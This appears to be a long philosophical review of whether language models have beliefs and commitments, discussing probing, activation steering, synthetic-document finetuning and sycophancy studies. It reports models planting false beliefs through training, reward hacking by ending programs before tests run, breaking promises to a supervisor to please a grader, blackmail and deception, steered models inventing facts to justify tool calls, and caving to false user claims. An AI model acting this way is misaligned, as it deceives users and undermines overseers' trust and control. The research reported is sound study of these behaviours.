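The model's values were estimated from its choices using inverse reinforcement learning. This method gives each state of the game a number, *g*, and adjusts the numbers until the model's moves tend to lead to states with a high *g*.

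The *belief-action gap* is the value that the model gives up by making its actual move instead of the best single move, judged by its own estimated beliefs and values:

*R* = max E[*g*(*s*, *a′*)] − E[*g*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *a* is the move the model made, and *g*(*s*, *a*) is the value of the state that *a* leads to from *s*. E is an average over the states the model might be in, weighted by the probabilities from the probes, and the maximum is over the four possible moves *a′*. A gap of zero means the model did the best it could, given what it seemed to believe and want.

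Suppose the probes give a probability of 0.7 that the model is in one cell and 0.3 that it is in the next. Going up leads to a state worth 4 from the first cell and 2 from the second. Going right leads to a state worth 1 from the first and 5 from the second. (Ignore the other two moves.) The expected values are

up: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4

right: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2

If the model goes right, the gap is 3.4 − 2.2 = 1.2.

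The average gap fell from 0.467 when the model moved without reasoning to 0.268 when it reasoned first. But the beliefs the probes recovered became less precise. In states it hadn't seen in training, the probe identified the exact cell 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent after. It was within one step of the correct cell 95.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 60.8 per cent after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can bring a model's actions into line with its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

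However, part of the improvement may come from how the gap is calculated. In the example, if the probes became less certain and gave each cell a probability of 0.5, up and right would both be worth 3, so the gap for going right would be 0. The gap would close without the model choosing any better, because the estimated belief would no longer favor up over right.

The same change makes it more valuable to know the true position. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a model given the true position could expect 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.3, which is 0.9 more than the best single move. With equal probabilities, it could expect 4.5, which is 1.5 more. Okcu and colleagues also measured this gain, which rose from 0.214 to 0.314 as the gap fell. The sum of the two, which compares the model's move with the best move in each possible state, fell only from 0.681 to 0.582.

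The estimated values are also poor predictors of the model's moves before it reasons. In unfamiliar states, they predicted 29.2 per cent of those moves, compared with 25 per cent for guessing at random among four moves. They predicted 45.2 per cent of its moves after reasoning. If the values barely describe what the model wanted before it reasoned, its moves will look inconsistent with them whatever it believed.

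The model has not necessarily lost track of its position, either. The activations for the prompt don't change while the model writes, and it can use them at every later token. The second set of probes read only the last three tokens of the trace, where the model is about to name a move and may have little need for its exact position.

The clearest failures to act on a belief were only three cases in which the model walked into a wall, even though it correctly answered that the way was blocked when the researchers asked about the same grid. These resemble the case of Ben, who says that the bridge is closed and then drives towards it. But the question may have drawn the model's attention to a wall that it had ignored when choosing its move.

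### When the choice settles

To study how choices formed during reasoning, Okcu and colleagues also cut off the reasoning trace at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions and forced the model to name a move each time. They counted a choice as settled at the first point after which the model's preferred move never changed. This typically happened about halfway through the trace.

The choice appeared in the text much later. For 753 decisions, the researchers could identify a concluding sentence that named the final move, with no later sentence naming a different one. In 99.87 per cent of these cases, the model's preference had settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens. This makes it look as if the model decides internally and then writes up its reasons.

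A sentence that announces a conclusion usually comes after the reasoning that supports it, so the figure is less dramatic than it seems. Only 37 per cent of choices had settled before any candidate move appeared in the text. The preferred move changed six times on average before settling, and at the start of the trace the model gave its eventual move a probability of only 0.34. So the choice mostly formed while the model was writing, though before it wrote the conclusion.

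When the model's preferred move changed, its answers about its surroundings rarely changed with it. For a smaller set of decisions, the researchers asked it six questions at each point, such as whether there was a wall to its left. Of 682 changes in its preferred move, only 14 coincided with an answer becoming right or wrong. In 66 of the 161 cases where it switched from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct. If the model was correcting a belief when it changed its preferred move, the belief was usually about something else, perhaps which route was shorter.

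Other models make simpler choices much earlier. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a model would call an outside tool, such as a weather service, to answer a request. In two open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 before the model wrote any reasoning. But *Why2Speak* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for a model deciding whether to intervene. When the model reasoned, probes did little better than a text-based predictor until near the end of the trace. When it had to answer directly, probes could read the decision at the end of the prompt.

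The difficulty of the task probably explains some of this difference. A model may tell at once whether a weather service will help with a question about the weather, but it has to work out a route through a maze. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) likewise suggests that models use more of their reasoning to choose between options when the task is harder. It found that gpt-oss-20b was uncertain early in its reasoning on mathematics problems, but that the steps after it settled on an answer seemed not to affect that answer.

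### Editing the text and editing the activations

To find out what causes a choice, researchers have to change something and see whether the choice changes. For 396 pairs of decisions, Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with the start of the reasoning from the other, in which the model had chosen a different move, and then forced an answer. On average, the model gave the move from the reasoning's original decision a probability between 0.60 and 0.67, depending on how much text they transplanted. It gave the move from the prompt's original decision between 0.13 and 0.17.

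Much of the transplanted text presumably described the other situation, including where the model was, so it may have changed the model's beliefs about the maze, and the model may have acted on those beliefs. A second experiment comes closer to isolating a bare commitment. The researchers added a sentence saying that, on looking at the grid again, the correct move was the model's second choice. The model switched every time when it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 per cent of cases even when that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence that named no move changed the choice in 9.6 per cent of cases.

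Editing the activations had much less effect. The researchers edited those for the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where they could read from the activations how settled the choice was. Pushing the activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6 per cent of the time, no better than a push of the same size in a random direction. At the layer where it worked best, replacing all the activations for those tokens with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8 per cent of cases.

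This comparison favours the text, because an added sentence changes the activations for all its tokens at every layer, while the replacement affected a single layer and left the rest of the trace available to the model. The researchers also edited activations associated with the choice of move rather than those their probes used to read the model's position, so they didn't test whether the model would have moved differently if it had represented itself in another cell. Researchers have run that kind of test elsewhere by altering Othello-GPT's internal board, and Sobotka and colleagues did so by shifting models' estimates of an opponent. Play usually changed in the expected direction.

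Esakkiraja and colleagues had more success with a longer-lasting edit. They calculated the average difference between the activations that preceded a tool call and those that preceded an answer without one, then added it to the model's activations throughout the prompt and the reasoning. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, the set of questions and whether the edit pushed towards or away from a tool call. Adding a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions.

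The edited models then argued for their new choices. In one case, a user asked Qwen to play the song "Baby Shark" when its only tool set the volume. Qwen normally replied that it couldn't play music, but after the edit it reasoned that the right response was to set the volume to 100, and did so. Two other models classified the changes in behaviour. On one set of questions, they agreed on 58 cases in which Qwen had switched to calling a tool. In 53 of these, they judged that it had mainly invented facts or wishes to support the call.

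The reasoning may still have contributed to the action. On the same questions, the push made Qwen call a tool in 62 per cent of cases when it reasoned first but only 29 per cent when it didn't. Perhaps the push changed the text slightly, the changed text influenced the next steps, and the effect grew. The reasoning would then be both a rationalisation and a partial cause of the action. Similarly, people can talk themselves into something when wanting it leads them to a bad argument that removes their last doubts.

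### Making a rival answer stronger

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* makes the strongest claim that internal beliefs drive a model's choices. The researchers gave models false statements, such as that the capital of France is New York, and then asked the corresponding question. They scored how strongly the activations encoded the true answer and the false one. The difference between the two scores ranges from 1, when the researchers could recover only the true answer, to −1, when they could recover only the false one.

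In Gemma 3 27B, the median difference was 0.45 for a plain question. It fell to −0.22 when the prompt attributed the false statement to an anonymous Reddit post, and to −0.40 when the source was the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. When the prompt only mentioned the wrong answer, as in "New York is a city", the difference was 0.34. The models thus responded to what the prompt asserted and to how reliable the source was, much as we would expect of a believer. The score predicted the final answer in 90 per cent of cases, compared with 72.8 per cent for a count of how often each candidate appeared in the written reasoning.

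The researchers then took activations in which a model encoded the answer it was not going to give, and added them at every tenth token of its reasoning until just before it answered. On factual questions, this shifted the balance between the two answers in the intended direction in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

These percentages are far higher than the 20.8 per cent in the maze, but they count any shift towards the other answer, however small. The two sets of results are much closer when only changes to the final answer are counted. A slightly stronger push changed the final answer in 28 per cent of cases, compared with about 5 per cent with random noise. The answer still changed in 19 per cent of cases when the researchers also made the model repeat its original reasoning word for word, so some of the effect doesn't depend on changes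 to the text.

The remaining difference has several possible causes. The push continued through the reasoning, whereas the edit in the maze affected at most 12 tokens near the end. The push also used activations the model had produced while encoding a rival answer, which carry more information than a single direction. Finally, the model only had to choose between two answers it had already encountered, while a move in the maze depends on several facts about the grid.

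These experiments may not change what the model *believes*. The researchers use "belief" to mean a concept that guides the response, which need not be something the model takes to be true. If someone keeps whispering "New York" to a tired quiz contestant, she may blurt it out while still believing that the capital of France is Paris. The only "action" in the experiment was also a final answer. To show that the model had changed its mind about the capital, the researchers would have to check whether the change carried over to other tasks, such as booking a flight for a diplomat visiting the French capital.

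### Facts taught by training

Some researchers have tried to change beliefs more thoroughly by training models on false documents, a method called *synthetic document finetuning*. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught 24 false claims to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, another model wrote about 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, as if the claim were true.

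Even a model that had only learned to recite the claim would repeat it when asked about cakes, so Slocum and colleagues set tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, to describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and to estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The trained models usually used the claims they had been taught, except for the most absurd ones.

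Models that only read the claim in a carefully written prompt used it in these tasks too. But when the researchers told them to answer from common sense and first principles, or had another model argue against the claim, the prompted models often abandoned it. The trained models mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other side.

An ordinary truth probe classified the false claims as true in both kinds of model. So a probe can classify a claim as true from a model's activations even when the model will give up the claim under mild pressure. The prompted models may have accepted the claims for the purpose at hand without believing them, like Cohen's lawyer.

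Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to turn acceptance of this sort into something more like belief. They put a false claim in a marked place in the prompt and counted a success only if the model acted on the claim and never cited the prompt as its source. The original model, Qwen3-8B, often acted on the claim but nearly always cited the prompt, so it succeeded on only 9 per cent of simple questions. After training on documents about 10,000 other false claims, with each claim in the marked place, it succeeded on 86 per cent.

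Training also changed the activations. When the original model processed a false claim, words such as "false" and "mistaken" were easy to recover from its middle layers. After training, they hardly appeared. But the new model dropped claims more readily when contradicted than models trained on one particular claim did, so it had moved only part of the way from using a premise to holding a belief.

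Teaching a model a claim doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in early experiments, models reliably stated the taught claim when asked but often failed to use it in later tasks. The researchers had to change the training to make models recall the claim more readily. Until then, the claim had worked more like an opinion than a basic belief.

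When a taught claim did guide action, its effect depended on the model's goals. Højmark and colleagues took copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained some copies on documents saying that the grader, the program that scores a model's work in training, rewarded finishing the task above all, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They trained others on documents saying the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

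The copies from late in the run broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if they had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent if they had learned it rewarded honesty. For copies from early in the run, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The documents described only what the grader and the leadership preferred, not how AI models behave, so the models weren't simply imitating an example. The most natural explanation is that the later copies cared more about the grader's approval, so their beliefs about what it rewarded had more effect on what they did.

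### A model that resembles Jo

None of the previous studies supplies a model that sincerely says one thing and acts as if another were true. The closest case is in *Shallow Beliefs*, where Jose and Stastny (2026) wanted to stop a known side effect of training. Models that learn to cheat on tests of their code, for example by ending the program before the tests run, often start to misbehave in other ways, such as deceiving users or trying to blackmail someone who threatens them. But a model trained with a prompt that permits cheating in this case learns to cheat without the wider misbehaviour.

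Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by teaching the idea beforehand. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described this kind of cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. The model then spoke well of cheating, applied the idea to related questions, defended it in debate and judged examples of cheating more favourably. By all the usual measures it had acquired the belief. Yet when they trained it to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had not been trained on the documents. Its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across separate training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model.

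Jo likewise says that race has nothing to do with trustworthiness, and can defend that view, but an older assumption affects how she treats people. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents changed what the model said about cheating without removing an older association between cheating and bad character. In a further experiment, they taught a model that cheats tend to judge actions by their consequences, a link it didn't already make. After the model learned to cheat, it reasoned more about consequences. Documents seem to have added an association more easily than they overrode one.

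The comparison with Jo is limited because her assumption about trustworthiness explains why she inclines towards Peter, whereas the model's association explains how further training changed it. Nobody has shown that the model drew on a belief that cheating is wrong when it later deceived people. The documents may also have strengthened the association by bringing up cheating so often. Still, the experiment shows that a claim can pass tests of sincerity, use and resistance to argument while something else in the weights determines how further training changes the model.

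### Does reasoning text work like a supermind?

Frankish's supermind changes what a person does by supplying premises she has adopted and is motivated to keep to. Some reasoning text partly fills this role for a model. A sentence about the correct move changes which move the model makes, and the model typically chooses its move in the maze while writing about the grid, so the text can't be just a report of a decision it had already made.

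Frankish expects explicit reasoning to take over when faster processes don't produce a solution, and the following results fit that idea. In the maze, an added sentence had the greatest effect when the model had no strong preference. In the experiments with false statements, Llama more closely followed an instruction about whether to trust the user or itself when it encoded both answers about equally (high conflict). When told to treat the user as authoritative, for example, it adopted the false answer in 53 per cent of high-conflict cases and 39 per cent of low-conflict ones. These results would also fit any system that weighs several influences.

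A simpler description is that the text holds the intermediate results of a calculation. A single pass through the layers can do only a limited amount of computation, and writing lets the model feed the result of one pass into the next. Someone multiplying two large numbers on paper uses the page the same way. If a friend secretly alters a digit, she will get the wrong answer. The page affects her answer even though she hasn't made a commitment to every digit on it.

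Both descriptions can apply to the same text, because Frankish counts working on paper as explicit reasoning. On his theory, it is explicit reasoning when the person does it intentionally and relies on each line because she believes she has accepted it. The experiments on reasoning text show that later steps depend on earlier ones. They don't show that this dependence comes from anything like a belief about having accepted a premise, or a desire to stick to it.

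In the maze experiment, Okcu and colleagues transplanted reasoning from another decision, then added an instruction to disregard it. The instruction changed the model's move in only 5.8 per cent of cases and produced the intended move in 1 per cent. A person who learned that her notes were about a different maze would stop relying on them. The result suggests that, at least in this small model, the transplanted text influenced the choice in some other way, since it continued to do so after the reason for relying on it had gone.

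## Is a model committed to what it says?

Suppose a woman tells a colleague that the ferry no longer runs on Sundays. If she means it, she will say the same tomorrow to someone who words the question differently. She accepts that nobody can get to the island by ferry this Sunday. If the operator shows her a new timetable with Sunday sailings, she takes the claim back. She knows that she said it, so she feels responsible if her colleague stays at home and misses a boat. Her commitment has four parts: holding to the claim over time, drawing its consequences, giving it up for reasons, and registering that she has made the commitment. The last part is necessary in Frankish's theory because a commitment guides people only through a basic belief that they have made it. Frankish denies that language models assert anything. But a model might have some of these parts and lack others, so researchers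 can test for each one.

### Whether a model ought to be consistent

A person who contradicts herself has made a mistake, but it isn't obvious that a language model that contradicts itself has made one. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish irrational systems, which break norms of reasoning that apply to them, from arational ones, such as toasters, to which no such norms apply.

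The argument starts from the idea that a false belief is defective. Someone who falsely believes she is head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. If a model has only learned to predict text, its internal states serve to match the text rather than to be true. That text is full of contradictions, so a model that reproduces them is doing what its developers trained it to do. Even a false picture of the world would not be a defect in such a model if it predicted the text well.

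Further training can change this. If raters reward true answers, training selects internal states partly because they help the model give such answers. Hofweber and colleagues think that these states may be beliefs and, if so, ought to be consistent. They admit that raters can reward only answers they believe are true. But teachers have the same limitation, and we still expect their pupils not to contradict themselves.

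Hofweber and colleagues extend the argument to credences, which they define using a model's probabilities for its next words:

*cr*(*p*) = *as*(*p*) / (*as*(*p*) + *ds*(*p*))

Here *as*(*p*) is the total probability of all the ways of saying yes when someone asks whether *p* is true, and *ds*(*p*) is the total for all the ways of saying no. If a model gives 0.6 to yes, 0.2 to no and the rest to evasive replies, its credence in *p* is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. They point out that the definition doesn't work for a model that lies.

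One argument that these credences should obey the laws of probability is based on accuracy. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain and 0.5 that it won't. We can score its inaccuracy by adding up the squared distances from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. If it rains, the score is 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34, and if it stays dry, 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would score 0.32 and 0.72, so they are closer to the truth whether or not it rains. The philosopher James Joyce proved that credences that break the laws of probability can always be improved in this way. The proof gives a model a reason to change its credences only if accuracy is one of its aims, so Hofweber and colleagues restrict the conclusion to models trained to be truthful.

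One view is that norms for revising beliefs over time don't apply to language models yet, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model. Retraining changes a model's beliefs from outside and isn't the model's own response to reasons. This view is plausible for a chatbot that only answers from memory, but less so for a coding agent. When a test fails, the agent receives new information about the code, and we would criticise a programmer who ignored it. At least within a session, it seems fair to ask whether a model changes its mind when it should.

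### Holding to a claim

Recent models usually give the same answer when someone repeats a question. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), researchers had models answer two survey questions ten times as each of many imagined respondents. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other. Rewording also makes little difference. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that models from five families gave the same moral verdict on both wordings in at least nine of ten cases, though ten is a very small sample.

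These results show that a model's answers are consistent, but not that the model is committed to them. In a new conversation, a model normally has no record of its earlier answer, so any agreement between the two answers comes from its weights. To test whether giving an answer affects later ones, researchers have to vary whether the model can see the earlier answer.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested whether showing a model its earlier answer affects how often it changes that answer, mainly using Gemma 3 12B. They asked for the latitude of a city and offered two options. They then passed on advice that supposedly came from another model and asked again. In some trials the second prompt showed Gemma's first answer, and in others it replaced the answer with "xx". Gemma changed its answer 13.1 per cent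 of the time when the answer was shown and 32.5 per cent when it was hidden. When the prompt showed the answer and gave no advice, Gemma never changed it. Showing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The first answer gave Gemma no new information about the city, so its influence fits a two-level account better than a single set of beliefs. Gemma also wasn't just copying the displayed answer. In an easier task, the researchers sometimes replaced its answer with a wrong one, and Gemma changed the displayed answer in 74.5 per cent of those trials, compared with 8.8 per cent when they showed its real answer. But a simpler explanation than commitment is that Gemma learned from conversations in which people mostly stand by what they have just said, so it tends to repeat an answer already in the text.

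Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. After a model judged whether the narrator of a short story had acted wrongly, they replayed the conversation with an added line from the user and compared the new verdict with the one the model gave without that line. In some replays, they also replaced the model's original verdict with a substitute that it gave only occasionally. Even without pressure from the user, the models tended to stand by the substitute as if it were their own, returning to their usual verdict only about half as often as they would have if they had ignored the substitute. Adding a written rationale strengthened this effect.

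Users can still talk models out of their answers. In an older study cited in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), ten models changed 46 per cent of their answers when asked only "are you sure?" Huang and Zhang found that the effect now depends heavily on the model and on what the user says. GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently than when the user made no comment, but a mild challenge that took no side added only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. Claude Opus 5's verdicts hardly changed in either case.

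The effects were about 40 points larger for stories on which a model's own verdicts had been divided, so models seem to hold most firmly to claims they would have repeated anyway. This weakens the comparison with human commitment, because if commitments are like de Sousa's bets, they should make the most difference when confidence is middling.

*Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh 2026) tested 60 models in nine conversations in which a user kept pressing for four turns, for example by insisting that 5 × 9 is 54. More capable and more recent models gave way less often, with a correlation of about −0.65 between capability and giving way. Some models gave way without breaking a commitment. When users asked for a false doctor's note, 94 per cent of the models' failures came in the first reply, before they had taken any position. In another conversation, every GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 model twice warned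 a student against leaving nursing school in the last semester to run an online shop. When the student asked, "Can you just be happy for me?", the models apologised for the warnings, as a friend might while still thinking the plan a bad one.

### Drawing the consequences

Anyone who claims the ferry doesn't run on Sundays shouldn't then recommend a Sunday crossing. Models can draw quite remote consequences from a claim. For example, the Llama model that had learned a false baking temperature used it to estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. Models are less reliable at standing behind each step of an argument.

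In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) asked 24 models to write proofs in a simple notation that a computer can check. The models often wrote a step that didn't follow from the earlier ones. When shown the same step on its own and asked whether it was valid, they often rejected it. Even the best models tested, which date from late 2024 onwards, had this problem.

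The proofs show that a model's judgement in one setting doesn't automatically govern what it writes in another. If a student wrote such a proof, we would call the error a slip and wouldn't conclude that she lacked commitments. We would expect her to withdraw the invalid step when she noticed it, along with everything that depended on it. To test a model for commitment, researchers would have to show it the invalid step as its own work and see how much of the proof it withdrew.

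*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) offers a different picture, in which a model has a mixture of views, each with some probability, and no single coherent view. One claim then supports another to the degree

1 − (total probability of the views on which the first is true and the second false)

If 10 per cent of the mixture consists of views on which the ferry doesn't run on Sundays but a Sunday crossing is possible, the support is 0.9. This is a reasonable way to estimate how far to trust a model, but a commitment isn't a proportion. If a woman says one thing to her colleague and the opposite to her neighbour, she has to withdraw one of the statements, however rarely she contradicts herself. A mixture of views imposes no such duty. Within one conversation, a model at least has access to its earlier claim and can make its later replies consistent with it.

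### Giving a claim up for reasons

A model that changes its answer under pressure may be correcting a mistake or just giving in, and the rate of changed answers alone doesn't show which. Huang and Zhang distinguished the two using arithmetic problems in which a model had to follow two counters through many rounds and say whether one of them passed a threshold. Without a challenge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out calculations in 15 per cent of its replies. Under four of the six polite challenges, it did so in 70 to 91 per cent, and these replies mostly ended with the right answer. Sonnet abandoned wrong answers far more often than right ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did the reverse. When a user was fairly confident of the opposite answer, Haiku changed its own in 98 per cent of the replies that contained no calculations.

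Evidence can also change a model's confidence by too much. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 in its answer and learns that an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. By Bayes' theorem, its credence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

The model should keep its answer, but with less confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found that when Gemma couldn't see its first answer, contrary advice lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have. In this example, a drop that large would take the model's credence to about 0.37, and it would switch. Advice that agreed with Gemma's answer changed its confidence by nearly the right amount. So Gemma gave too much weight to disagreement, and also to its own earlier answer when that answer was visible.

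In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) looked at what happens when a claim loses one of its supports. They told a model to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. In one case candidate B had priority, and the scores were 7 for A, 9 for B and 5 for C. The model chose B. The user then withdrew the statement that B had priority and asked again. The answer should still be B, because B also has the highest score. In other cases another candidate had the highest score, so the answer should change.

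Ten open models all got the initial question right. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1 per cent of the time when the answer should change but only 46.7 per cent when it should stay the same. Letting them reason briefly raised the second figure to 74.5 per cent. Telling them to review the remaining evidence helped only a little.

Some of this may be a sensible reading of the conversation, since people who withdraw a remark and repeat their question usually expect a new answer. But in some of the written reasoning, the models left out the original candidate and compared only the other two. They had apparently treated losing one reason for a choice as losing the choice itself. To revise a commitment properly, a system has to keep track of the reasons for it, and these models often didn't. The largest of them had 32 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may do better.

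### Moore's paradox

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in 1942 that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The two halves could both be true, because it can rain without the speaker believing it. But a speaker who asserts the first half presents herself as believing it, then denies that she does. The absurdity comes from the act of asserting, so there is nothing odd about a pupil reading "It is raining" aloud from a worksheet and adding that she doesn't believe it.

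Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, used Moore's paradox to test whether models understand what assertion requires. They took 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", and gave each three alternative endings: "but I don't believe that", "but that's okay" and "but it isn't". They told twelve models (eleven open models of various sizes and Claude Haiku 5.5) that someone called Robin had sincerely said one of these sentences, and asked whether it made sense. Overall, the models accepted the "that's okay" sentences most often and the contradictions least often, with the Moorean sentences in between. People rank the three in the same order. Each family of models rejected the Moorean sentences at least as often when the researchers reworded them, so the models weren't just recognising a familiar string of words.

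Zheng and colleagues then kept the same words but made Robin a pupil who reads the first half from a worksheet and adds a comment. This raised the models' acceptance of Moore's kind of sentence by 53 percentage points when they reasoned first and by 40 when they didn't. Acceptance of the harmless sentence rose by only 6 and 15 points. When Robin instead said "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which wasn't on the worksheet, the classroom setting made little difference to how often the models accepted it. Most of the models therefore responded to whether Robin was asserting the claim or reading it out.

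The last part of the study compared how models predict what a speaker will say with how they interpret what she says. The researchers described twelve situations that differed in what Robin knew, what she believed and what she was doing. They asked each model how likely she was to say each of four sentences in each situation. Separately, they gave the model one of the sentences and asked how likely each situation was. If listeners work out what people mean by imagining what those people would say, they should attribute Moore's sentence only to situations in which they would expect to hear it.

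As listeners, most of the models often accepted situations that they had ruled out as speakers. When they reasoned first, they did this for 27 to 58 per cent of the ruled-out situations, depending on the family, which was more than when they answered directly. In one situation, Robin has good evidence from an inspection report that a glass walkway is safe, but she can't bring herself to believe it. As speakers, most of the models expected her to deny that the walkway was safe, but as listeners they thought she might well say, "The walkway is safe, but I don't believe that."

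Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. The reasoning traces partly support this, since the Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of theirs. But the mismatch is less damaging than it sounds, because on the researchers' own analysis Moore's sentence makes sense for the person on the walkway. The models' answers as listeners were therefore right, and only their answers as speakers are more questionable. A listener who hears an odd sentence also has to choose the best available explanation, even if she would have expected the speaker to say something else. It would help to know whether people's answers in the two tasks match any better.

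The experiment tests whether models understand commitment, and they understand a good deal of it. It can't show whether they have any commitments of their own, because every question was about Robin. A person can understand commitments without having made any, and can make them without being able to explain what they involve. A test of whether models have commitments would have to use their own statements. Suppose a chatbot says that Balzac was married in Berdychiv and, when the user asks whether it believes this, replies that as a language model it has no beliefs. It has then said both halves of Moore's sentence. We can't tell from the disclaimer alone whether the chatbot never asserted the first half, as Frankish would say, or has picked up a mistaken disclaimer about itself.

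### What models report about themselves

To register a commitment, a model would need an internal state about its own statement that affects what it does next. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, found a state that meets part of this description. They asked three small models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City", to which one wrong answer was Hillary Clinton. They kept only the wrong answers that the model could recognise as wrong when asked a separate question, such as where Clinton was born. They then let the model continue from its answer to see whether it would take the answer back. It did so for between 1.5 and 26 per cent of these wrong answers, depending on the model and the type of question.

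Yang and Jia trained a probe on other questions to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, then applied it to the activations just after the model's answer. The probe wasn't very good at telling whether these answers were correct, but much better at predicting whether the model would take them back. When they pushed the activations in the "wrong answer" direction, the models took back more than 70 per cent of their answers, right and wrong alike. When they pushed the other way, the models took back almost none.

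So an internal state that concerns the model's latest answer helps determine whether the model stands by it. Frankish's theory needs this kind of connection between the levels. But the state seems to register whether the answer is right, not whether the model has vouched for it. Researchers could adapt the reading-aloud test to look for a state that registers vouching. They could compare a model's activations after it gives its own answer with those after it quotes the same answer from someone else, then check whether any difference affects how the model responds to a challenge.

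In Shkolnikov's guessing game, models reported choices they had never made, so a model's statements about its commitments are poor evidence that it has registered any.

Models' descriptions of their own character also match their behaviour only loosely. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, had 24 models rate themselves on 15 statements about altruism and then make 17 forced choices, such as whether a friend with 100 dollars should keep it or donate it. Their self-ratings averaged 77.5 per cent of the way up the scale, and they chose the altruistic option 65.6 per cent of the time. Grok 4 Fast rated itself at 89 per cent and chose altruistically 56 per cent of the time, while the corresponding figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 81 and 85 per cent.

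Andric calls the average gap overconfidence, but the two percentages measure different things. Someone who ticks "agree" beside "I enjoy helping others" hasn't predicted how often she will choose the generous option. The choices were also advice to a friend, and a generous person may hesitate to give away someone else's money. More tellingly, models with higher self-ratings weren't reliably more altruistic in their choices (the correlation was 0.36, which could be due to chance with only 24 models). If a self-description works as a commitment, making it should change what the model does afterwards. Researchers could test this by asking for the self-description first in half the conversations.

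### Three candidates for a premising policy

A premising policy has to last long enough to guide more than one piece of reasoning. It also has to be the model's own, meaning that the model adopted it and can drop it in response to reasons. Claims in a reasoning trace, instructions in the prompt and positions fixed by training meet these requirements to different extents.

The case for treating a claim as the model's own is strongest when it appears in a reasoning trace, since the model wrote it while working on the problem. Such a claim can also guide later steps, as the experiments on reasoning text showed. But it may be unavailable after the reply. When Huang and Zhang replayed conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro, they couldn't include its hidden reasoning, so Gemini had to continue from its visible answer alone. With GPT-6 Astra, they could attach an encrypted record of the reasoning to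 each replay. Whether a premise lasts into the next turn can therefore depend on how a company has built its software. Pressure from users can also distort the written reasoning as well as the answer. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found this in tests of five models that handle images as well as text, and in the most easily swayed model it happened in about 60 per cent of cases.

An instruction in the prompt usually lasts for the whole conversation and can have a wide effect. *FIGS* (2026) reports that eight recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, gave in to users less often when a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) told them to put accuracy first. Nearly all the failures came after the first reply, when a standing policy is most useful. But someone else wrote the instruction, and the model didn't choose whether it would be included. A model that follows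 it is in a position like that of Ally, who reasons from the premise that her client is innocent because of her job.

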